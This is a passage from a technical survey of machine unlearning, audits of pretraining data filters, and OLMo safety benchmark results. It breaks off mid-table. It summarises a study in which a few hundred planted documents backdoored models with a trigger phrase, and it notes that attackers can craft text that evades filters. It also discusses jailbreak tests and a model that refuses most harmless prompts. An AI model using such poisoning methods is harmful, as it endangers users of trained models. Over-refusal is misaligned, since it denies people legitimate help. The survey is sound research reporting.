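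Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched a planned insertion, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted copies make up only 0.016% of the larger corpus, and the perturbed models did no worse on general tests.

The unlearning test used the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, whose training data included passages from little-read books and biographies of invented people. Each method had to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times in training. Keeping the other half intact was a demanding test of precision, because those texts came from the same sources and had appeared just as often. A third group of texts, which had never appeared in training, was used to check whether the damage spread further. Ideally, the model would match the standard model on the texts to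 be removed and stay unchanged on the other two groups.

None of the three methods, RMU, representation rerouting (a form of circuit breaking) and SatImp (which weights the loss token by token), achieved this, though SatImp came closest. Each moved the model towards the standard model on the texts to be forgotten, but also made it worse on the texts to keep and on the unseen ones. Wei and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so they repeated the test with the texts the model was supposed to keep as the retain set instead. The pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse than before.

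These results, from real pretraining with a known number of copies, suggest that the methods did not leave the rest of the model intact. The methods apparently removed not only the details of particular people but also something about the whole class of text, such as how these biographies are written.

The standard model is an imperfect reference because it trained without any of the inserted texts, including the half that the unlearned model should keep. This matters for the biographies. The perturbed models assigned higher probability than the standard models even to unseen biographies, because they had learned the template from the ones they trained on. A model retrained without only the targeted half would presumably do the same, so the ideal score is somewhat above the standard model's. This does not explain the damage to the texts that should have stayed.

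The test also covers only heavily repeated text. For texts that had appeared once, membership inference on the same 8B model reached an AUC of at most 0.58, which leaves very little to measure before and after unlearning. In separate 1B models, the team inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, and by the end the models no longer showed signs of having memorised them. Finding no trace of the texts after running an unlearning method on such a model would not show that the method had worked.

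Filtering experiments produce similar reference models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge under further training better than a model with circuit breaking did, which suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed it. However, the filter removed millions of whole documents, so the comparison provides little evidence about removing one person's biography.

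### Undoing data with an earlier checkpoint

Published checkpoints also allow a different kind of unlearning. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a checkpoint from before the model met the forget set. They train the checkpoint on the forget set and record how each weight changes. Then they subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

unlearned weights = final weights − α · (checkpoint after training on the forget set − checkpoint)

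The number α sets the strength. When a retain set is available, Rezaei and colleagues measure its effect on the checkpoint in the same way and add a multiple of that effect. An older method computes the change from the final model instead. They expected that method to work less well because the final model has already learned the forget set, so training on it again has a different effect.

In one experiment, researchers took OLMo 2 7B after roughly 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, trained it on TOFU's data about 200 invented authors, and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. They also trained a reference model on the other 180. GPT-4o judged whether each of the unlearned model's answers was closest to the true answer, a false answer or the reference model's answer.

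| Method | Forgotten authors: true answer gone | Forgotten authors: matches the reference | Other authors: knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| Change computed from the final model | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82% | 45% | 83% |
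| Checkpoint just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |

RMU looks best in the first and last columns, but the middle column shows that the answers it produces rarely resemble those of a reference model that was never trained on information about the authors. The RMU model often declined to answer, while the reference model made up an answer.

Even the best checkpoint matched the reference model less than half the time, but this may understate its success, because the reference model's answers about unknown authors are made up. A second reference model trained with a different random seed would probably produce different answers, and comparing the two would show how much agreement to expect.

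Another test measured whether unlearning could restore lost knowledge, which a method can't do by making the model withhold answers. Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo on false statements about well-known people and other entities, and its accuracy on 1,051 questions about them fell from 49.8% to 37.6%. Subtracting the change computed from the last clean checkpoint raised accuracy to 47.8%, recovering about five-sixths of the loss. Even using the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens raised it to 45.7%. SatImp reached only 40.3%, and NPO, RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy further.

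On a benchmark of 29 books, four of which the model had to forget, NPO appeared successful when judged by the overlap between its continuations and the forgotten text, which was 0.15, slightly less than the reference model's 0.17. But membership inference with the Min-K% method still identified the forgotten books perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.45 for the reference model. Using the checkpoint from just before the model trained on the books gave an AUC of 0.37, and using older checkpoints gave AUCs as low as 0.04. An AUC that low also reveals which books were forgotten, because an auditor can reverse the test's predictions.

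The method depends on knowing when the data first entered training. In a smaller experiment, Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the invented authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. When they used checkpoints saved before both stages, TOFU's statistical test could not distinguish the resulting models from the reference model. When they used a checkpoint saved between the two stages, the test showed a very clear difference.

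In all these tests, the targets were introduced after the main pretraining, so a clean checkpoint existed. One may not exist for ordinary pretraining text, because developers shuffle the data and a widely quoted text will appear in the first few billion tokens. A clean checkpoint would then have to be so early that it might not help much, judging by the weak results at 500 billion tokens on TOFU.

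### How exact a reference can be

Even when a reference model's training settings match the original's, as Yoon and colleagues recommend, the reference is one draw from many possible models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) rebuilt its references from independent draws and compared the effect on individual held-out facts. At the 90th percentile, the difference was 0.93 nats (a unit of log-probability), or a factor of about 2.5 in the probability the model assigns to an answer. For one model family it was 2.92 nats, or a factor of about 19. An unlearned model within this range of the reference is as close as anyone can expect, so a claim of an exact match for a single fact has little meaning.

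Removing a single document from the training data may not detectably change the model. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats retraining as perfect unlearning and examines whether an evaluator could still fail to identify which data had been removed. In one of its examples, the original and retrained models were barely distinguishable. A test that shows no difference between an unlearned model and the retrained model is therefore convincing only if the same test distinguishes the original model from the retrained one.

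Training reference models may come to require less compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fits many pretraining experiments into a single run of a model based on OLMo 2 1B. In one experiment, the team removed from the new run's data every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorised. The original and new models form a pair much like Hubble's, but with real web text as the target. Other experiments in the same run also changed the data, so the two models' training data differs by more than those sequences.

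### Finding everything that has to go

Unlearning benchmarks specify the forget set, which is the training data a model should forget. But a songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song, not list every page that quotes it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to identify the forget set, using 4,616 hit songs, 50 books and six models, including both sizes of Olmo 3.

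They searched Olmo 3's midtraining data for "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word runs that also occur in the data cover 94% of the lyrics, and 25-word runs cover 56%. The matches come from at least 147 documents, including a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich. Some songs match text written before they were. For example, seven-word matches cover about a fifth of "Red Terror", which was released after the data was collected, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

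For each model, Jha and colleagues picked 50 works that the model could partly recite and built forget sets from search results. As a check, they also built a forget set directly from the evaluation passages. They then applied SimNPO and counted the passages the model could no longer continue word for word, both from the 50 works and from other works it should have kept. The table shows the results for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose own training data was searched.

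| Source of the forget set | 7B: chosen works | 7B: other works | 32B: chosen works | 32B: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of a pretraining sample | 1% | 3% | 43% | 31% |
| Exact matches in the midtraining data | 2% | 3% | 45% | 36% |
| The tested passages themselves | 100% | 72% | 100% | 97% |

Unlearning had almost no effect on the 7B model when it used the search results. Using the passages themselves stopped both models from reciting the chosen works, but also removed most of their ability to recite anything else. The results also depended heavily on the unlearning method. Averaged over three models, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the chosen passages with the keyword-search forget sets. UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions, removed 98.2% with the same sets, but also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works.

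Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the corpus. The model may also have learned a general reluctance to recite, which would explain why it stopped reciting works with little in common at the same time. A model retrained without 50 songs would presumably still know the others, so this result differs from the effect of deleting the songs from the training data. However, Jha and colleagues aimed only to stop recitation and do not claim to have removed data.

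Liu, Lin and colleagues tried to find the forget set through its effect on the model. Their method looks for training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as that of an unwanted output, and puts examples with opposite gradients in the retain set. They tested it on the "Howdy!" habit in OLMo 2, with gradient difference as the unlearning method. A classifier then estimated the probability that each answer was free of science fiction. This probability averaged 0.91 with their method, 0.57 with keyword search and 0.87 when they drew the forget set from the true labels.

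Much of the search's advantage over the true labels came from its choice of retain set. When Liu, Lin and colleagues kept their forget set but chose the retain set at random, the figure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Knowing exactly which examples taught a habit is therefore not enough to remove it well. All of these selections also did a lot of damage on unrelated prompts, where overlap with the expected answers was between 0.42 and 0.56, compared with 0.84 when the researchers picked both sets at random and the habit survived.

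### The objection from paraphrases

One objection is that even open training data is never fully known, because exact searches miss paraphrases and translations. The tool that Jha and colleagues used can also miss a match when the capitalization differs. The counts in Dolma are lower bounds for the same reason. Text that these searches miss still affects models. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models retrained without any exact copy of a passage could often still complete it.

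Hubble gives more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases of the biographies, without repeating the original wording. When prompted with only a person's name, the 8B model trained on many paraphrases produced personal details more accurately than the one trained on the same number of exact copies. The varied wording apparently taught the model the facts better. A developer who removed one version of a biography from such a corpus would leave the other paraphrases in place, and those contributed most to what the model learned.

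A reference model accounts for paraphrases without anyone having to count them, because it trains on the same retained paraphrases as the original model did. Paraphrases are hardly a problem for random details about invented people.

This reply defends Hubble and the tests on invented authors, but not Krishnan and colleagues' experiment on OLMo or the work on songs, which use real text and have no retrained reference. If a model in those studies still produces an answer, nobody can tell whether unlearning failed or the model learned the answer from a paraphrase. The reply also would not satisfy the patient in the example, who wants the information itself gone. To remove it, the developer would have to search the training data by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for test questions in a small part of Olmo 3's data, and add any matches to the forget set.

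## Auditing data filters: what they miss and what they wrongly remove

Building a forget set requires finding every text that should be removed, and so does filtering data before training. A data filter keeps some text it should have removed and removes some it should have kept. A filter audit measures both kinds of mistake by examining the text, without training a model.

### How an audit works

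The auditor draws one random sample from the removed text and another from the kept text. Readers label each document as harmful or harmless according to a written definition, ideally without knowing which sample it came from. The auditor can estimate precision, the share of removed documents that deserved removal, from the removed sample alone. The auditor needs both samples to estimate recall, the share of harmful documents that the filter removed, because recall also depends on how many harmful documents are still in the kept text.

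In a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, 0.1% are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

Even at these rates, the filter leaves 50,000 hazardous documents in the corpus and discards about 10 million harmless ones. Its precision is only about 9%, because the corpus contains 999 harmless documents for every hazardous one. The developer could raise the threshold for removal. If that lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%, the filter would discard only about a million harmless documents but leave 200,000 hazardous ones.

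An auditor could estimate this filter's precision by reading a few hundred removed documents. Recall is much harder to estimate because only about one kept document in 20,000 is hazardous, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. The upper bound would therefore be about 3 million missed documents, three times the number of hazardous documents in the whole corpus. Small labelling errors would also distort the estimate. If readers wrongly marked one harmless document in a thousand as hazardous, the auditor would estimate that the filter had missed about a million documents instead of 50,000.

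Auditors can learn more from the same amount of reading if they sample unevenly. They might read many documents that a classifier scored just below its threshold and few of the others, then weight the results to match the corpus. This approach finds near misses, but it will rarely find a hazardous document that scored very low, such as one that describes a dangerous method in everyday words. To test for such misses, an auditor can run known hazardous documents through the filter and count how many it removes, though the result applies only to documents of that kind.

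Developers sometimes do part of an audit themselves. *mOSCAR* (2024), which introduces a multilingual collection of web pages with their images, examined 1,000 documents that its toxicity filter had removed in each of English and French, and found 568 with toxic content. That is 28% of the documents examined if the count covers both languages, or 57% if it covers only 1,000 documents. Either way, the filter had removed many documents that were not toxic. Because the check covered only removed documents, it could not measure how many toxic ones the filter had missed.

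### C4's word list

The best-known audit of an open corpus is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, the cleaned web text that both Longpre and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues used in their toxicity experiments. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep obscene and offensive terms out of a search engine's suggestions. The audit compared C4 with a version made without this step.

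The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. A word list therefore removes reports, court judgments and book chapters more often than short posts, even if the listed words are equally rare in both.

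Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list also targeted hateful text, which some of the other groups may contain, so the 31% is not quite an estimate of the filter's precision. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual.

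The list also removed text in some dialects far more often than in others. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier was built from tweets and may often mislabel web pages, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 were labelled African American English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text and note that hateful writing often contains no listed word.

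### How Ai2 filters Dolma and Dolma 3

Later developers tried to avoid these errors. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites the loss of legal and medical text from C4 as a reason to identify adult pages by their web address alone. Its team banned 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the words in them. The team also avoided classifiers based on page text because earlier research had found that such classifiers removed too much text from minorities.

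Ai2 used classifiers to filter Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). For Dolma 3, Ai2 returned to filtering web pages by address. The table lists the main safety filters for both corpora.

| Corpus and text | Rule | Amount affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, web pages | Delete sentences that score 0.4 or more for "hate" | 7.3% of characters |
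| Dolma, web pages | Delete sentences that score 0.4 or more for "NSFW" (obscene language) | 5.5% of characters |
| Dolma, web pages | Replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses if a page has five or fewer | 0.02% of documents |
| Dolma, web pages | Delete the page if it has six or more | 0.001% of documents |
| Dolma 3, web pages | Delete pages with banned web addresses | 0.9% of documents |
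| Dolma 3, academic PDFs | Delete private types of document that contain personal data | 4.9% of documents |

The two Dolma classifiers are small models trained on online comments that people had labelled with categories such as insulting, threatening or obscene. They score each sentence separately, and Ai2 deleted only the sentences that scored too high. An article that quotes one slur therefore loses only a sentence, whereas C4's filter would have removed the whole article. But sentences from an abusive post also stay in the corpus if they sound mild on their own.

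Ai2 tested a far stricter threshold, which would have removed 34.9% of characters as hate and 29.1% as obscene. Models with about a billion parameters did better on standard tests when trained on the more strictly filtered text. Ai2 chose the looser threshold because it needed enough text for a corpus of its planned size, and Soldaini and colleagues also mention the risk of removing harmless text. They set the threshold at 0.4 by reading sentences that the classifiers had flagged in one snapshot from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives part of the web. That was a reasonable way to check precision, but it could not measure how many toxic sentences the classifiers had scored near zero.

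Ai2 searched for personal data using fixed patterns because a model-based detector would have been too slow on trillions of tokens. A pattern search cannot detect a home address or a diagnosis. Soldaini and colleagues print the patterns, so anyone can check them for gaps. The phone number pattern matches three digits, then three, then four, as in North America. It would miss a French number written as five pairs of digits, and it would wrongly match many ten-digit product codes. For program code, Ai2 also ran a tool that detects passwords and access keys, and removed every file with a match.

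Ettinger and colleagues list no toxicity classifier and no removal of personal data among the processing steps for Dolma 3's web pages. The blocklists, from RefinedWeb and the similar corpus FineWeb, target adult sites and spam, so they would not remove abusive comments below an article on a newspaper's site.

A rough calculation suggests that the address filter missed more than half of the sexually explicit pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found sexually explicit content on about 2% of Common Crawl pages. If that figure holds for the pages behind Dolma 3, the filter, which removed 0.9% of all pages, caught at most 45% of the explicit ones, even if every page it removed was explicit. The 2% is approximate because the 2021 study covered only 1% of the archive's files. Later steps may also have removed some of the missed pages for other reasons.

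Ai2 has a classifier that recognises adult content in Dolma 3, but uses it to sort pages by topic. On 20,000 test pages, 89% of the pages it classified as adult were labelled adult, and it identified 57.5% of all pages with that label. If Ai2 had used it as a filter, it would have wrongly removed few pages but missed more than four in ten adult pages. Language models supplied the labels in the classifier's training data, so these figures may partly measure agreement between models.

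Ai2 filtered the PDFs more carefully. One language model read the first page of each document and judged whether it contained sensitive data, such as a government ID number, or linked private details to a named person. A second model read the first 5,000 characters and identified the type of document. Ai2 then removed about 8 million documents that contained personal data and were of a type not meant for the public. This rule keeps a conference paper that names its authors and their employers but removes a bank statement with the same information. The method would miss a bank statement scanned into the appendix of a long report, because neither model reads that far.

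Outsiders can check much of this work. Ai2 published its code for both corpora and its classifiers for Dolma, and the original web pages are in a public archive. An auditor can therefore repeat the filtering, recover the deleted sentences and label a sample of them. The PDFs are harder to audit because Ai2 collected them itself and released only those that passed. Outsiders can search the released PDFs for personal data, but they cannot easily sample the removed ones to see how many were harmless.

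### Whose text harm filters remove

Public code also let outsiders compare Dolma's toxicity classifier with others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped them by the person's gender and origin (Western or post-colonial). They then counted how many mentions each of seven filters would remove.

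| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
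| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Dolma's classifier removed mentions of women two to three times as often as mentions of men. Nearly all of the first five filters, which target harmful text, removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin. Perspective showed almost no difference, but it also removed very little.

These figures do not measure how many removals were mistakes, because Stranisci and Hardmeier did not have people label the removed sentences. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor, so a filter that correctly removed pornography would produce part of this gap. Correct removals can still leave a corpus with less text about women, and a developer might want to add other text to compensate. The study also covers only people well known enough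 to be in Wikidata, who are mostly men and mostly Western.

The filters also disagreed about which sentences were harmful. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check, which the makers of the Pile used, flagged 2,155, but only about 950 sentences were on both lists. If every sentence on either list was harmful, Dolma's classifier missed at least 31% of the harmful sentences and Profanity-check at least 44%. If many of the sentences were harmless, at least one of the filters had poor precision. An auditor can therefore tell, without labelling any sentences, that the two filters cannot both be accurate by the same definition of harm.

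The filters in the last two rows select for quality by keeping pages that resemble a trusted source. Developers sometimes expect them to remove toxic text as well. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text. The filter based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones.

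This matters for Dolma 3, where selection for quality and topic affects which web pages remain far more than the address filter does. The released pool has 9.67 billion web documents, and the final training mix includes 3.15 billion of them. Ai2's quality classifier selects for different features than the Wikipedia filter did, since its examples of good text include chatbot conversations and simple explanations of difficult subjects. It may therefore remove more toxic text, or less. Researchers can find out by comparing toxicity in the pool and the mix, which are both public.

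### Personal data and passwords

Audits of other web collections suggest that pattern searches and address filters miss some personal information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of captioned images for training image models. It found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. A résumé links a name to an address, employer and education, and most of that information has no fixed pattern to search for.

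The company Truffle Security searched Common Crawl's December 2024 archive for passwords and access keys. According to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), the company found about 12,000 that still worked, including some that gave full control of an Amazon cloud account. About 63% appeared on more than one page. Testing whether a key works is an unusually reliable way to label it because the result doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

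Dolma 3 draws on Common Crawl archives up to that month, but OLMo may not have trained on the keys. Website owners often leave keys in a page's program code, which Ai2 discards when it extracts the readable text. Anyone can search the released corpus for keys that remain. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes a search of the original Dolma's program code, covering seven programming languages, for email addresses, phone numbers and keys. The researchers checked a random sample of the matches by hand to see how many were real, but the search would miss a key in an unfamiliar format.

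### How much the residue matters

No filter removes everything, so auditors have to consider what harm the remaining text could do. A single working password can cause harm if a model reproduces it. One more insult among billions of sentences probably changes nothing, and even models trained on clean text wrote toxic continuations in the experiments described earlier. Hazardous knowledge is an intermediate case, because a model may need many documents to learn to use it.

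A 2025 result seems to suggest that the hazardous text a filter misses is dangerous even when it is a tiny share of the corpus. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to make models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain rare phrase. A few hundred documents were enough, and the number was nearly the same for models of different sizes, although the larger ones trained on much more text. If ordinary hazardous text had the same effect, the number of missed documents would matter more than their share of the corpus, and the 50,000 in the invented example would be alarming even though they make up only 0.005% of the kept text.

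The result may well not carry over to real hazardous documents. The rare phrase appeared almost nowhere else, so the model did not learn any other response to it from the rest of the corpus. The model could also learn the same simple reaction from every planted document. Real hazardous documents use ordinary technical words that appear in millions of harmless pages, and any two of them may share few facts. A model would have to combine information from many such documents to learn a working method.

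Experiments give mixed evidence on how accurate a data filter must be. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* worked despite an imperfect word list, but Rathi and Radford's token filter tolerated few errors. Nobody has established how much of the material that filters miss is safe to leave in a large model's training data.

The planted-document result applies more directly to deliberate attacks. Someone who knows a filter's rules can write documents that pass it, and needs to plant only a few hundred of them. An ordinary random-sample audit would almost certainly miss them.

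The number of copies also affects how much a missed document matters. Ai2 cut Dolma 3's web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. This should help with passwords that appear on several copies of a page, but less with passwords that appear on different pages. Ai2 then repeated the pages that its quality classifier rated highest, which could include a clear, well-written account of a dangerous method. An auditor should therefore count how often each missed document appears in the final mix.

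### Whether to publish the filter and the removed text

Outsiders need both the filter and the text it removed to do a full audit. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list only because they had a version of the corpus made without it. They published that version, and they argue that anyone who releases a web corpus should also document the text they exclude. If a developer reports removing 8% of a corpus for safety but doesn't release the removed text, outsiders can't tell whether it was weapons research or school chemistry.

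The objection to publishing the removed documents is that a good filter gathers dangerous text in one place. In the invented example, one document in a thousand is hazardous before filtering, but about one in twelve of the removed documents is. A more precise filter would raise that share. Somebody trying to undo the filter would also need the removed text, and publishing it would spare them the work of collecting it. Publishing removed personal data would cause the harm that the filter was meant to prevent.

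Publishing the filter without the documents it removed is only a partial solution, because if the original pages are in a public archive, anyone with enough computing power can run the filter and collect what it removes. A published word list or classifier also helps people write text that avoids detection. But keeping the filter secret gives limited protection, because a capable language model can now sort documents by subject without the developer's classifier.

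How much developers should publish about a filter depends on the kind of text it removes. Toxic posts are already easy to find, so publishing a toxicity filter and its results adds little risk, and the C4 and Dolma audits show the benefit. Soldaini and colleagues say they would give up some reproducibility where individuals could suffer significant harm. They replaced personal data with placeholders and gave people a form for requesting removal. For hazardous knowledge, researchers can publish everything about a filter for proxy knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A developer with a filter for truly dangerous text could let a few trusted auditors label random samples and publish only the estimated precision and recall. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors, but they would learn far more than most developers now disclose.

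Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Google's report on Gemini, a closed model, says only that the company filters harmful content according to its own policies. Its report on the open-weight Gemma model mentions rules and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content" but doesn't describe them further. The reports they examined for Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok-2 do not mention such filtering, though Anthropic has since published research on it.

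*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report runs to more than 150 pages, but its statement on safety filtering is brief, gives no thresholds or amounts, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Outsiders can test Beam on a hazardous subject, but if it fails, they cannot tell whether a filter removed the relevant text or the model never learned it.

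## How safe OLMo models have been found to be

An audit of training text gives only indirect evidence about how a model will behave. Researchers have also tested OLMo's behaviour directly, and the results depend on whether they tested a base model, an assistant or a whole system.

### Base models, assistants and systems

Base models have had no training in when to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared checkpoints from several families, including Apertus and Llama, and found that base models almost never refused and often wrote toxic text, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. Anyone who builds an assistant on the Olmicro base models therefore has to add safety training.

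An assistant can refuse a request on its own, and a system can add a separate moderation model that checks the request, the answer or both. The industry consortium MLCommons calls a model without such a check a "bare model". In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two Mistral models each rose from "Fair" to "Good" when the system also moderated their output.

Ai2's moderation model, WildGuard, classifies whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. People who download OLMo can run it without WildGuard, so a test of the two together is weak evidence of how OLMo behaves on its own.

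### What Ai2 measured

Ai2 measured the toxicity and truthfulness of the first OLMo. It used a wider set of safety tests for OLMo 2 and the same set while developing Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 safety score is the average of six tests, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as follows:

| Test | Prompts | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 harmful requests, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright | Safe answers |
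| DoAnythingNow | 300 harmful requests combined with a well-known type of jailbreak | Refusals |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts covering 13 jailbreak methods | Refusals |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 adversarial prompts | Safe answers |
| WildJailbreak-Test | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written like jailbreaks | Refusing the harmful prompts and answering the harmless ones, with equal weight |
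| XSTest | 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them | Refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones |

WildGuard labels the answers in all six. Ai2 removes a Think model's written reasoning before scoring, so harmful details in the reasoning do not count if the final answer is a refusal.

Ai2 kept four further tests out of development and the average. StrongReject uses more jailbreaks, ToxiGen prompts models to write hateful sentences about demographic groups, BBQ measures stereotyping, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge.

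### Scores by training stage

The table gives the safety average at each stage of post-training, where higher is safer. Each Qwen 3 figure is for the mode that matches the OLMo model, either with or without reasoning.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final | Comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | OLMo 2 7B 91.1, Qwen 3 8B 78.4, Apertus 8B 71.1 |
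| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | OLMo 2 32B 84.2, Qwen 3 32B 81.6, Gemma 3 27B 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | Nemotron Nano 9B 72.1, Qwen 3 8B 68.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | K2-V2 70B 88.5, Qwen 3 32B 69.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | The same |

The Instruct models score well above most models of similar size. But the 7B version lost 2.3 points during reinforcement learning and ended 3.5 points below its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B. The decline reflects a weakness against some jailbreaks rather than a general loss of safety. Nearly all of the loss during reinforcement learning came from two jailbreak tests. The model's score fell from 82.9 to 75.2 on DoAnythingNow and from 85.2 to 79.2 on JailbreakTrigger, but barely changed on HarmBench and XSTest. DoAnythingNow also accounts for most of the gap with OLMo 2 7B, which scored 92.0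 on it. The newer model scores higher on HarmBench, at 94.9 compared with 88.8.

The Think models' safety scores started much lower. Ai2 trained the Instruct models from the Think models after supervised fine-tuning, and at 7B a short second round of fine-tuning raised the average safety score from 65.8 to 89.5. Either the new examples or the switch to answering without written reasoning could explain the rise. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the answers to the safety prompts in the Think data, so the Think models may have learned to respond to such prompts as R1 does.

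The 32B Think model's score of 68.8 is for the first version, from November 2025. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 extended reinforcement learning on the same data from 750 steps to 2,300, and the average safety score rose to 83.6. The model refused 71.7% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, up from 25.6%, but answered fewer of the harmless ones, 92.3% instead of 99.7%. Ettinger and colleagues credit the longer training with gains in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and describe most other scores as largely unchanged. They do not explain the 15-point rise in safety, which is larger than most of the gains they discuss.

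### What the average hides

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would score about 82 on this average, higher than Qwen 3 32B in either mode. It would get full marks on four tests, 50 on WildJailbreak-Test and, if all XSTest prompts count equally, 44 on XSTest.

K2-V2 has the highest average safety score in the 32B Think comparison, at 88.5, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. OLMo's high scores do not come from refusing everything, since its final 7B and 32B Instruct models answered 98.0% and 98.8% of those prompts and both scored about 93 on XSTest.

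The 32B Instruct model has the opposite problem. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused 83.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and answered 86.9% of the harmless ones. Preference tuning raised the share of harmless prompts it answered to 99.6% but cut the share of harmful prompts it refused to 51.5%. The final model refuses 60.5% of the harmful prompts, so it complies with about four in ten of these disguised requests despite its average score of 89.5.

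The safety average does not include stereotyping. Some BBQ questions describe two people without giving enough information to choose between them, and a biased model picks the one who fits a stereotype. On these questions, the 32B Think model's bias score rose from 6.9 after supervised fine-tuning to 12.3 in Olmo 3.1, the worst in its comparison table, while its safety average rose by almost 19 points. BBQ also measures only which answer a model chooses. *FairStress*, a benchmark Ai2 released in October 2026, examines how models defend and explain decisions about people, and reveals demographic differences even where the decisions themselves look fair. Ai2 is adding it to its standard evaluation software.

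Toxicity was one of the two things Ai2 measured for the first OLMo, but most assistants now score too similarly on it to be told apart. Every final Olmo 3 model scores 100 on ToxiGen, as do most rival models. OpenThinker3 7B still scores 97.4, even though its safety average is only 31.6.

### Dangerous capabilities

WMDP is the only one of the ten tests that measures dangerous knowledge. Ai2 used 734 questions, a fifth of the full benchmark, covering biology, chemistry and hacking. Ai2 reports the share of wrong answers, so a higher number means a safer model. The results are easier to read as the share of right answers.

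| Model | WMDP questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
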